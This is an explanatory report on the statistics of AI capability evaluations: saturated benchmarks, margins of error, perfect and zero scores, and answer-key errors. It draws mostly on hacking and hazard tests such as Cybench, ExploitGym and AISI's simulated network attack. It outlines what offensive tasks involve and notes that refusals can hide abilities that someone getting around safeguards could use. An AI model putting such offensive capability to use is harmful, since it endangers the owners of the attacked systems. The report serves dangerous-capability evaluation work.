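David Slater, who co-founded the security-testing firm Armadin, reached a similar conclusion about public hacking tests. He said his team had written them off as "totally saturated" by late 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). That seems early, since Anthropic's newest model in November 2025 still failed about one in five first attempts on Cybench. Armadin's agents may have had better software around the model, or more attempts.

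#### The harder tests

Two new tests left more headroom:

- **ExploitBench** uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each of 16 steps towards full control, so partial progress counts.
- **ExploitGym** has 898 real vulnerabilities from V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. A model has to gain full control to score, but its authors estimate that this is possible for only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, and found that its results hold for any cap of 50% or more.

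Epoch AI combined these with other hacking tests, about fifteen in total, using a version of the item response theory method behind its general capabilities index. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend in AI hacking ability since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend came from four tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Anthropic's own test on smart contracts, and simulated network attacks run by AISI.

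Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which means turning known weaknesses into working attacks. The direction of the gap seems fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. The 90% confidence intervals overlap, at 3 to 13 months ahead of trend for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

#### The checkpoint

The remaining confusion was about which version of Mythos Preview people had tested. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the much stronger version that Project Glasswing participants received in April. Some published scores came from the early checkpoint, which really was very close to GPT-5.5.

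The only Mythos Preview result on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft test in which models write rules for detecting attacks, comes from an early version of the model. The outside testers whose findings Anthropic summarised in its April system card also had an early snapshot. Epoch AI notes that people who saw a tie weren't necessarily wrong, because they were describing a different version. Assessments changed after organisations such as AISI tested the April version.

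#### How much of the tie came from each?

The two causes are easier to separate by asking what each kind of test would find for each version. On Epoch AI's account, the answers are:

| Mythos Preview version, compared with GPT-5.5 | Test near its ceiling | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | close scores, similar ability | close scores, similar ability |
| April version | close scores, different ability | Mythos Preview ahead |

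The ceiling effect produces a false tie only when the April version takes a test near its ceiling. The early checkpoint's scores were accurate for that checkpoint, and the mistake was to apply them to the April version. A harder test would not have corrected this, because the early checkpoint would have tied with GPT-5.5 there too. Testing the April version on Cybench would not have shown the difference either, because scores on Cybench are near the ceiling.

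Epoch AI doesn't count how many of the early comparisons had each problem, so there is no basis for estimating how much of the tie was due to the ceiling. Its index does suggest how large a difference the tests could have missed. If the early checkpoint was about level with GPT-5.5, nearly all of the April version's lead came from improvements between the two checkpoints. The saturated tests couldn't show those improvements, and the early checkpoint was scored before they were made.

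### How far the comparison can be trusted

Epoch AI had to combine scores that different organisations produced in different ways. AISI tested models from several companies itself, but many other results come from the developers. OpenAI counts a capture-the-flag challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and Anthropic allows eight attempts on its smart-contract test, while most of the other tests count only the first attempt. Epoch AI treats these as separate tests and tries to put them on one scale, but it can't correct for differences in the software each company gave its model.

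CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular, shows how hard this is to check. Mythos Preview scored only 29.2%, so the test has plenty of headroom. Irregular told Epoch AI that scores from different developers were comparable. However, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later launch announcement from Anthropic, states in a footnote that each lab's scores come from unique tasks. Both statements can be true if Irregular matched the task sets for difficulty, but readers can't confirm that from the published scores.

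The same problem affects comparisons outside hacking. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) charts 18 comparisons from Anthropic's April card, and Mythos Preview leads the best listed competitor in 17 of them, by a median of 13.1 points. R&D World notes that Anthropic ran Mythos Preview with its own software and took the competitors' scores from their developers' publications, which nobody had independently verified.

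The case also involves only one pair of models in one domain, and it came to light because researchers released harder tests within a few weeks. It proves that a tie can hide a real difference, but not how often this happens. It gives no reason to assume, for example, that the five open-weight models that tied on HPCT differ in biology.

### Finding vulnerabilities

An attacker also has to find a weakness before exploiting it, and Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview is at finding them. It found no unsaturated benchmark that measures how well models find vulnerabilities in source code, so it had to rely on what happened when companies used the model.

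Those companies found many more bugs. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious new vulnerabilities publicly recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a weaker model might also have found many of these bugs if companies had spent as much on the search. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased.

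The most direct comparison with earlier tools comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program and one of the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But with so few bugs left to find, this test may have had a ceiling, and even a much better model might have found little more.

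These reports are also weak evidence about the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, credited its results to frontier models in general, including OpenAI's.

A test that Anthropic built on OSS-Fuzz, in which a model has to find vulnerabilities and then exploit them, may be the closest to a suitable benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 61.5% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Mythos 5 in 80%. The test can distinguish between Anthropic's models, but Anthropic has not released it, so OpenAI can't run GPT-5.5 on it.

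## How can a reader tell that high scores no longer separate models?

A reader can often do a first check with just the two models' published scores and the number of questions in the test. Readers usually have to do the calculation themselves. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on AI evaluation (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

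### The margin of error on a gap

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would typically move if the test had a different set of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked right or wrong:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap more than 1.96 times that standard error is statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

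Suppose two models score 88% and 85% on a test with 1,273 questions, the size of WMDP's biology section. The standard error of the gap is 1.35 points, so the three-point gap is 2.2 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from 0.3 to 5.7 points. With only 322 questions, as in VCT, the standard error would be 2.7 points, and the same gap could easily be noise.

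Miller also calculates that, under fairly favourable assumptions, a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point gap 80% of the time. If we add the run-to-run variation from another of his examples, a test with 322 questions could reliably detect a gap of about 10 points with one answer per question, or about 6 points with ten answers. The close rivals on VCT were within three points of each other.

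Repeat runs help only up to a point, because they don't remove the luck of which questions are in the test. In Miller's example, even unlimited repeats would remove only two-thirds of the variance. So a reader should check how many different questions the test has, and be wary of a small margin of error that comes from running a few questions many times.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Anthropic's Firefox test has a similar problem, because almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs.

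Published margins of error may also be too narrow for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. If that applied to the invented models, their gap would shrink from 2.2 standard errors to between 0.9 and 1.3, and we could no longer tell them apart.

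### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues built an index that compares the best model on a leaderboard with the fifth best. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the top five are hard to tell apart. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the best score, s1, and the fifth-best score, s5, as fractions.
2. Replace the number of questions, n, with a smaller "effective" number, n^0.5 (the square root of n). Use it to calculate the standard error of the gap between s1 and s5.
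3. Divide the gap by that standard error: R = (s1 − s5) / SE.
4. Calculate the index: S = exp(−R²).

Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins. The right-hand column below gives the gap between the first and fifth models for each bin.

| Level of saturation | Index S | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | below 0.01 | more than 2.15 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
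| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Very high | 0.9 or above | less than 0.32 |

Suppose the invented scores of 88% and 85% are the highest and fifth-highest on the 1,273-question test. Using the square root of 1,273, about 36, as the number of questions gives a standard error of 8.1 points. R is then 0.37 and S is 0.87, so saturation is high. Using all 1,273 questions with the same scores gives a standard error of 1.35 points, an R of 2.2 and an S of 0.007, so saturation is very low.

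Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would look unsaturated almost regardless of the scores. The square root is a reasonable way to put 60 tests on one scale, but it is less suitable for judging whether a single test separates models, because it discards most of the evidence from a long test.

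Akhtar and colleagues' sensitivity analysis confirms how much the choice matters. Using the full number of questions hardly changes the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same bin. The other 49 must have moved towards "less saturated", since a larger effective size can only lower the index. Akhtar and colleagues report that most of them moved to a neighbouring bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five also moves about half of the benchmarks to a different bin.

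It makes sense to calculate the index both ways and see whether the answers agree. The table does this for the invented scores and four real tests. The HPCT scores are Reflection AI's for open-weight models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) is the source for the SWE-bench Verified row, which uses a spread of 1.3 points among the top five, at scores of about 80%. The scores for the other two tests come from Akhtar and colleagues.

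| Test | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | S with n^0.5 | S with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1,273 | 3 points | 0.87 | 0.007 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.3 points | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| HPCT | 100 | 1 point | 0.998 | 0.98 |

On HPCT and SWE-bench Verified, the top five models are close together whether we use the full number of questions or its square root as the sample size. On MATH-500, whether they are close depends on which we use. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, a gap of 11.4 points is almost nine standard errors with the full number but only 1.2 with the square root, which fails the usual 95% criterion.

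A high index can also mean that scores have stopped rising before reaching the ceiling. HPCT has one of the highest possible index values, though its best score is 61%. The reader has to check separately how close the scores are to the ceiling.

### What the index found across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-based benchmarks, using the square root of the number of questions. Of these, 29 scored 0.7 or above: 15 had "high" saturation, and 14 had "very high" saturation (0.9 or above). If they had used the full number of questions, at most 25 would have scored 0.7 or above, because no more than 11 of the 15 benchmarks in the "high" bin would have stayed there.

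They then looked for properties that predict saturation. When they analysed all the properties together, age and test size were the steadiest predictors. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a modest trend that wasn't statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the method, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same scores.

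Several features that people expect to protect a test from saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice answers, and the two groups were of similar age. After adjusting for age, Akhtar and colleagues found that neither citation counts nor frequent use by developers predicted saturation.

The result on private test sets matters most for hazard tests, because evaluators often restrict access to the questions to prevent leaks. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%. The data are compatible with both no effect and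 a large benefit from secrecy. The 60 benchmarks also include none of the biology, chemistry or hacking tests discussed in the earlier sections.

### "No significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

When the gap between two models' scores isn't statistically significant, the models may be equally good, or the test may have too few questions to detect a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on VCT and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%. With 322 questions, the 90% interval for the gap runs from a lead of about 4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to a lead of about 8 points for Claude Mythos 5. The interval would be wider if it accounted for differences in how the two models were tested.

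To show that two models are equal for practical purposes, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, such as two points. The models count as equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The standard method, two one-sided tests, amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval (the gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies within the margin.

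*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of an existing one, performs as well as the original. None of the claims stated a margin in advance, meaning the largest difference that would still count as equal performance, and none came with the question-by-question results a reader would need to check it. Singh concludes that the published evidence can't support the claims, not that any of them is false.

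Singh's formula for the number of questions is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

where d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and m is the margin. It assumes that the models really are equal and gives an 80% chance of proving it. Across 1,707 comparisons, mostly between compressed models and their originals, the median value of d was 12%, which means 1,855 questions for a margin of two points. Models from rival developers probably disagree more often. If two of them disagreed on a quarter of VCT's questions, its 322 questions would be enough to show that they were within about seven points of each other, but no closer.

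Models with the same or nearly the same overall score often get different questions right. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the two models had the same score, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. In one experiment, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems. One version alone solved 9.1% of the problems, and the other alone solved 8.5%.

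Whether scores count as equivalent can depend on the chosen margin. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people to compare ten models' answers with expert reference answers. Eight models had similar ratings. All 28 pairs among them were equivalent with a margin of five points, but only 24 were with a margin of three. Scores can also differ significantly yet fall within the margin, as four models' scores did between Korean and English puzzles in *NOLLI* (2026), where the differences were under five points and the margin was ten.

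An equivalence test can mislead, though, if the questions are too easy. In the first section's example, two models of clearly different ability scored 98.2% and 99.3% on easy questions. A long enough test of such questions would show that their scores are equivalent within two points, but it would be wrong to conclude that the models are equally capable. A developer who argues that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one needs to show equivalence on questions that the models don't all get right.

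#### Comparing question by question

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is usually more precise than comparing their average scores. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, then add almost no noise to the comparison.

Suppose the invented models at 88% and 85% disagree on 9% of the questions, with 6% solved only by the better model and 3% only by the other. Comparing the models question by question then lowers the standard error of the gap from 1.35 points to 0.84, so the same three-point lead is 3.6 standard errors instead of 2.2. Averaging several answers to each question also lowers the standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison on HumanEval's 164 problems at about 4 points, or 1 to 2 points with averaging.

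Readers can seldom tell whether high scores still separate two models because they usually lack the results for each question. A developer could give them enough information, without revealing any hazardous content, by publishing how many questions both models solved, how many neither solved, and how many each solved alone.

### Perfect scores

The usual formula for the standard error fails on a perfect score. If a model solves 35 of 35 tasks, the formula gives √(1 × 0 / 35) = 0, as if the score had no uncertainty.

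Scores slightly below 100% cause a milder version of this problem. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) measured whether worked examples help AI agents make plans that respect a user's preferences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the examples raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.094 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.002. Claude already had a perfect score on 35 of the 47 tasks without them. The smallest effect the experiment could in theory detect was also smallest for Claude, because scores at the ceiling hardly vary. Shah therefore recommends checking how many tasks are at the ceiling, and calls effects too small to detect "unresolved" rather than absent.

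For a perfect score, we can calculate the uncertainty exactly. If a model's true success rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of solving all 35 is p^35. The lowest value of p that we can't reject at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p^35 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 0.918

A score of 35 out of 35 is therefore compatible with a true success rate of about 92%, or one failure in every 12 tasks. (This is a one-sided bound. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is 90%.) The bound for other test sizes follows in the same way:

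| Perfect score | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74.1% |
| 35 of 35 | 91.8% |
| 100 of 100 | 97.0% |
| 350 of 350 | 99.1% |
| 1,273 of 1,273 | 99.8% |

A quick approximation is that the failure rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of tasks.

Two models with perfect scores on a short test can differ a lot. Three open-weight models succeeded in every attempt on part of ABC-Bench, but that part covered only ten problems. If we treat those problems as a sample from many similar ones, any of the three models could fail a quarter of the rest.

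Which row applies depends on the question. Mythos Preview's 350 successful attempts on Cybench show how reliably it solves those 35 challenges. For estimating the share of similar challenges it could solve, the sample size is only 35, and the lower bound is closer to 92%. That bound assumes the other challenges are like those in the test, and the calculation doesn't cover harder ones.

### Errors in the answer key

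The gap between the best score and 100% is headroom only if the marking is correct, and audits of popular benchmarks have found surprisingly many errors.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, including 35.5% with tests so strict that they reject many working solutions. If all of these flawed problems were impossible to solve, no model could score above 83.6%, which is less than four points above the best systems' scores in September 2026.

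The true ceiling can't be quite that low, because the top ten systems together solved 91% of the problems. Some models must be getting past the flawed tests, possibly because they saw the original code in training. For any test, the ceiling is at least the share of tasks that one or more models have solved, provided those successes are genuine.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

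FrontierMath contained errors even though experts wrote and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) says the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. A reader who compared an old score with a new one could mistake the effect of the corrections for progress.

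Flawed questions can also change how models rank. *BenchMarker* (2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that removing badly written questions changed the order of the models more than removing random questions did.

Error rates in multiple-choice tests vary widely. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports an automated audit of 1,682 coding questions, which found that 43.2% did not have exactly one correct answer that matched the key. In one question, the key accepted option A and rejected option C, although the two were identical. By contrast, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared a sample of MMLU, the general-knowledge test, with an earlier expert review that had found flaws in 9 of 373 questions (2.4%).

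Even the lower error rate matters near the top of the scale. If the answer key for WMDP's biology section were wrong on 2.4% of questions, that would be about 31 questions, and a model that answered everything correctly would score around 97.6%. For a model scoring 95%, errors in the key would account for almost half of the missing marks. Errors can also spread from one test to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that JudgeBench, which tests AI models as judges of other models' answers, had inherited a wrong answer from MMLU-Pro.

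One easy way to find errors is to look at the questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with several statistics exams and found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. Before the correction, a perfect student would have scored 92% on the multiple-choice part. But automated methods miss many errors. Those in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* found only 22 to 44% of the flaws that experts had identified.

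The software that extracts a model's answers can introduce errors even if the answer key is right. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, the model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

All of these audits cover coding, maths, statistics or general knowledge. There is less evidence on hazard tests, and most of it comes from hacking tests. Anthropic found grading errors in its Cybench results, and Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks have descriptions that are too vague. Restricted biology questions are harder for outsiders to audit, so a reader has to rely on the evaluator's own checks.

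### A short checklist

When two high scores look alike, or one looks slightly better, a reader can go through these steps:

1. **Count the different questions.** Ignore repeat runs, and be cautious if many of the questions are variations on the same problem.
2. **Calculate the standard error of the gap.** If the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors, call it unresolved. If it is only a little more, remember that published margins tend to be too narrow.
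3. **Use the exact bound for a perfect score.** The true success rate could be as low as 0.05^(1/n).
4. **Calculate the saturation index with both n^0.5 and n.** If the two versions disagree, don't rely on the label.
5. **Estimate the real ceiling.** Look for an audit of the answer key, and for tasks that at least one model has solved.
6. **Ask what "comparable" means.** Look for a margin that the evaluator set in advance, a 90% interval that lies inside it, and questions hard enough that a better model could have scored higher.

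## What does a score near zero show?

A perfect score can hide failures that a longer test would have found, and a zero can hide successes in the same way. Developers can cite a zero as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so it matters whether the zero comes from the model or from the way someone tested it. There are five common causes:

| Cause | What the zero reflects |
|---|---|
| The tasks are far too hard | The model's limits, although a tie between two such models comes from the test |
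| All-or-nothing scoring of a long task | Mostly the test, since the model may have completed most of the steps |
| Too few attempts | The test |
| Refusals | The model's safety training, which says little about its ability |
| Weak prompts, tools or budgets | The test |

### How zeros arise

Some zeros are accurate. Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench, has another test called FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge at the hardest level, Elite. But Astra succeeded 63% of the time on Easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% of the time on Hard ones, compared with 17% for Sol. The Elite results alone would make the two models look equally capable.

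All-or-nothing scoring can give even fairly capable models a zero on long tasks, as in the first section's ten-step example. If an attack has 32 steps, a model that gets through each one 90% of the time and stops at its first failure will finish only 3.4% of its runs, and it has a 70% chance of finishing none of ten.

Refusals can hide large differences in knowledge. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared models on two versions of WMDP-Chem. In the multiple-choice version, the models almost never refused, and OpenAI's o1 scored at least 70%, compared with 45% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In an open-ended version, both models complied with only 10–15% of the requests. A grader who marked refusals as wrong would have scored both models at 15% or below, mostly erasing the gap of at least 25 points.

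Low scores caused by refusals are a particular problem for outside evaluators who can test only the public version of a model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but the model may still have the ability, and someone who gets around the safeguard could use it.

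A model's score also depends on how much text it is allowed to process. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per task in its suite of short hacking tasks, so that it can compare results over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under this limit, and always solved all six without it.

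AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that about 8% of the tasks in this suite were solved only when models had 10 million tokens or more. Tasks that take a skilled person longer also need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

Separating failures like these from real limits takes judgement. METR (2024), a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, recommends starting with basic elicitation, which means using prompts and tools to bring out a model's abilities. It then recommends treating the remaining failures differently depending on whether more elicitation would probably fix them. If a model fails because it formats its commands wrongly, for example, an attacker could probably fix that in an afternoon.

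### Zero successes in ten attempts

We can calculate the uncertainty of a zero as we do for a perfect score, with successes and failures swapped. The highest true success rate compatible with n failures in n attempts is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 26% for ten attempts and about 7% for 40.

A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail all ten attempts at a task about 60% of the time. That success rate is still high for a dangerous task, because an attacker can keep trying. Someone who runs the model 100 times has a 99% chance of at least one success.

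It's hard to use a few attempts to predict a model's success over many. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) found that the standard prediction methods have statistical weaknesses that make them less accurate, especially when data are limited. If every attempt failed, there is almost nothing to extrapolate from.

Testing a model only a few times per task also makes it hard to tell which tasks it can't do. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that tasks with identical true success rates can have different observed rates after a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on each of 20 tasks and gets three attempts at each. On average, it will fail all three attempts on about 15 of the tasks. A reader might conclude that only those 15 are beyond the model, although all 20 are equally hard for it.

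### AISI's 32-step network attack

The best-documented floor in hacking tests is on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

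If AISI had reported only completed attacks, every model it tested before April 2026, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, would have scored zero. But it also counted completed steps, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16, the most of any model before Mythos Preview.

Some of the earlier zeros were nearly inevitable because AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at most 10 million tokens per run. It later found that no model could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million. Those older models might well have failed with more tokens too, but their zeros don't show that they would have.

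Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Completed attacks alone were weak evidence that it was better than Opus 4.6, which finished none of its ten. Fisher's exact test, which is often used to compare small counts, gives a p-value of 0.21, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. The step counts are more informative, although AISI published the range across runs rather than a margin of error.

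In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.37). If the true rates were 60% and 30%, an evaluator would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even GPT-5.5's own score changed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier reported 2 successes in 10 runs, and with so few runs, one more success raises the score by ten percentage points.

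Extra runs needn't be expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says a full run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 for Opus 4.6. At that price, 42 runs would cost about $3,600, though some models cost more and each run takes time.

It's important to know where a model failed. A second AISI simulation, "Cooling Tower", covers an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never finished it. That version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the result was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. The newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts.

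Step counts don't always show why a model stopped. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a model could stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a plan for long enough.

### Estimating the chance of a rare success

Evaluators can also use milestones, the intermediate steps in a task, to estimate how likely a model is to finish a task it has never finished. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a way to do this in a 2024 paper that tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities.

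The evaluators first ran the whole task several times. If every run failed, they divided the task into ordered milestones, started the model from a prepared state at each one, and multiplied the success rates together to estimate the success rate for the whole task. If a model passes each of four milestones 30% of the time, it will finish the whole task 0.8% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 120 full runs, on average, to see one success. Ten runs at each milestone take only 40 shorter runs and would typically produce about three successes per milestone. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* says that when success is very rare, evaluators without milestones could need to run a multi-hour task hundreds of thousands of times.

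If the model couldn't pass a milestone, an expert helped it. The evaluators generated several possible next actions and ranked them by how likely the model was to produce them. The expert chose the highest-ranked one that would make progress. Choosing the option in position i multiplied the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i+1)), so the estimate fell quickly if the expert had to look far down the list.

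Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods, mostly with GPT-4o, on tasks that models could sometimes finish. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone, then compared the estimates with the true success rates.

The milestone estimates were accurate when a run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order. They were too low when any run with the right final answer counted, because models sometimes reach the answer by a route the method doesn't count. Counting every right answer is closer to what matters in practice. For seven of the ten tasks, the true rate lay outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval.

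The expert method was worse, and its estimates showed little correlation with the true success rates. Its formula gives a step a success probability of 1/2 even when the expert accepts the model's most likely action, so a model that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimated success rate of one in 1,024. Both methods make models look less capable than they are, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

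#### What a record of zeros says about many attempts

Sometimes a model fails at every milestone as well. In DeepMind's four-part task "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. DeepMind still reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that one full attempt would succeed. The bound is so small because the method multiplies four low success rates, one for each milestone. If we start by treating all success rates as equally likely, ten failures in ten runs give an average estimate of one in 12 for each milestone, and multiplying the four estimates gives about one in 20,700. The bound is higher than this average because it allows for uncertainty.

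In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) found that, for the same record, the chance of success over repeated attempts depends on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of passing each of four milestones and gets 20 attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about 0.01%. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 1.6%, more than 150 times as high.

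The "Implement paper" record guarantees a risk below 1%, at 97.5% confidence, only up to a certain number of attempts by an attacker. The calculated limit is 185 attempts if failures send the model back to the start, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress. Many real tasks are probably closer to the second case, because an attacker who has broken into one machine can often return to it.

Even these limits depend on the model doing no better in real use than from the prepared states, and on there being no other route to the goal. The test doesn't check either assumption, and Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that the second often fails.

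### Does partial credit reward easy steps?

One objection to partial credit is that the early steps of a task are often easy. A model that stops after step 11 of AISI's attack has completed 34% of the steps, but its chance of taking over the network might still be close to zero. An average can also rank models wrongly. Suppose model A always stops after step 20, while model B finishes 30% of the time and otherwise stops after step 10. Model A has the higher average, 20 steps compared with 16.6, but model B is more dangerous.

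Partial credit can't replace the completion rate, but it adds information when the completion rate is zero. Steps that every model passes don't affect the gap between two models, because they add the same number to each score. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, for example, diverged only after step 11.

The later steps of AISI's attack may also be harder, so extra steps near the end would be worth more than extra steps at the start. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model stopped at its first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 21% of runs, and one averaging 22 would finish about 46%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs and Mythos Preview finished three, so both fell short of these rates. Ten runs are too few to be sure, and real models can recover from mistakes.

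Scoring can take this into account. In 2024, METR argued that a good measure of dangerous capabilities should be continuous and "evenly-spaced", so that a given increase means about the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. A raw count of steps doesn't guarantee that, but an evaluator could weight each step by the time it takes a human expert, or by how often models pass it. Naming the stages, as AISI does, also helps readers see what a model achieved as well as how many steps it completed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart with nine milestones, ending in full control of the network.

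### How fast a floor can lift

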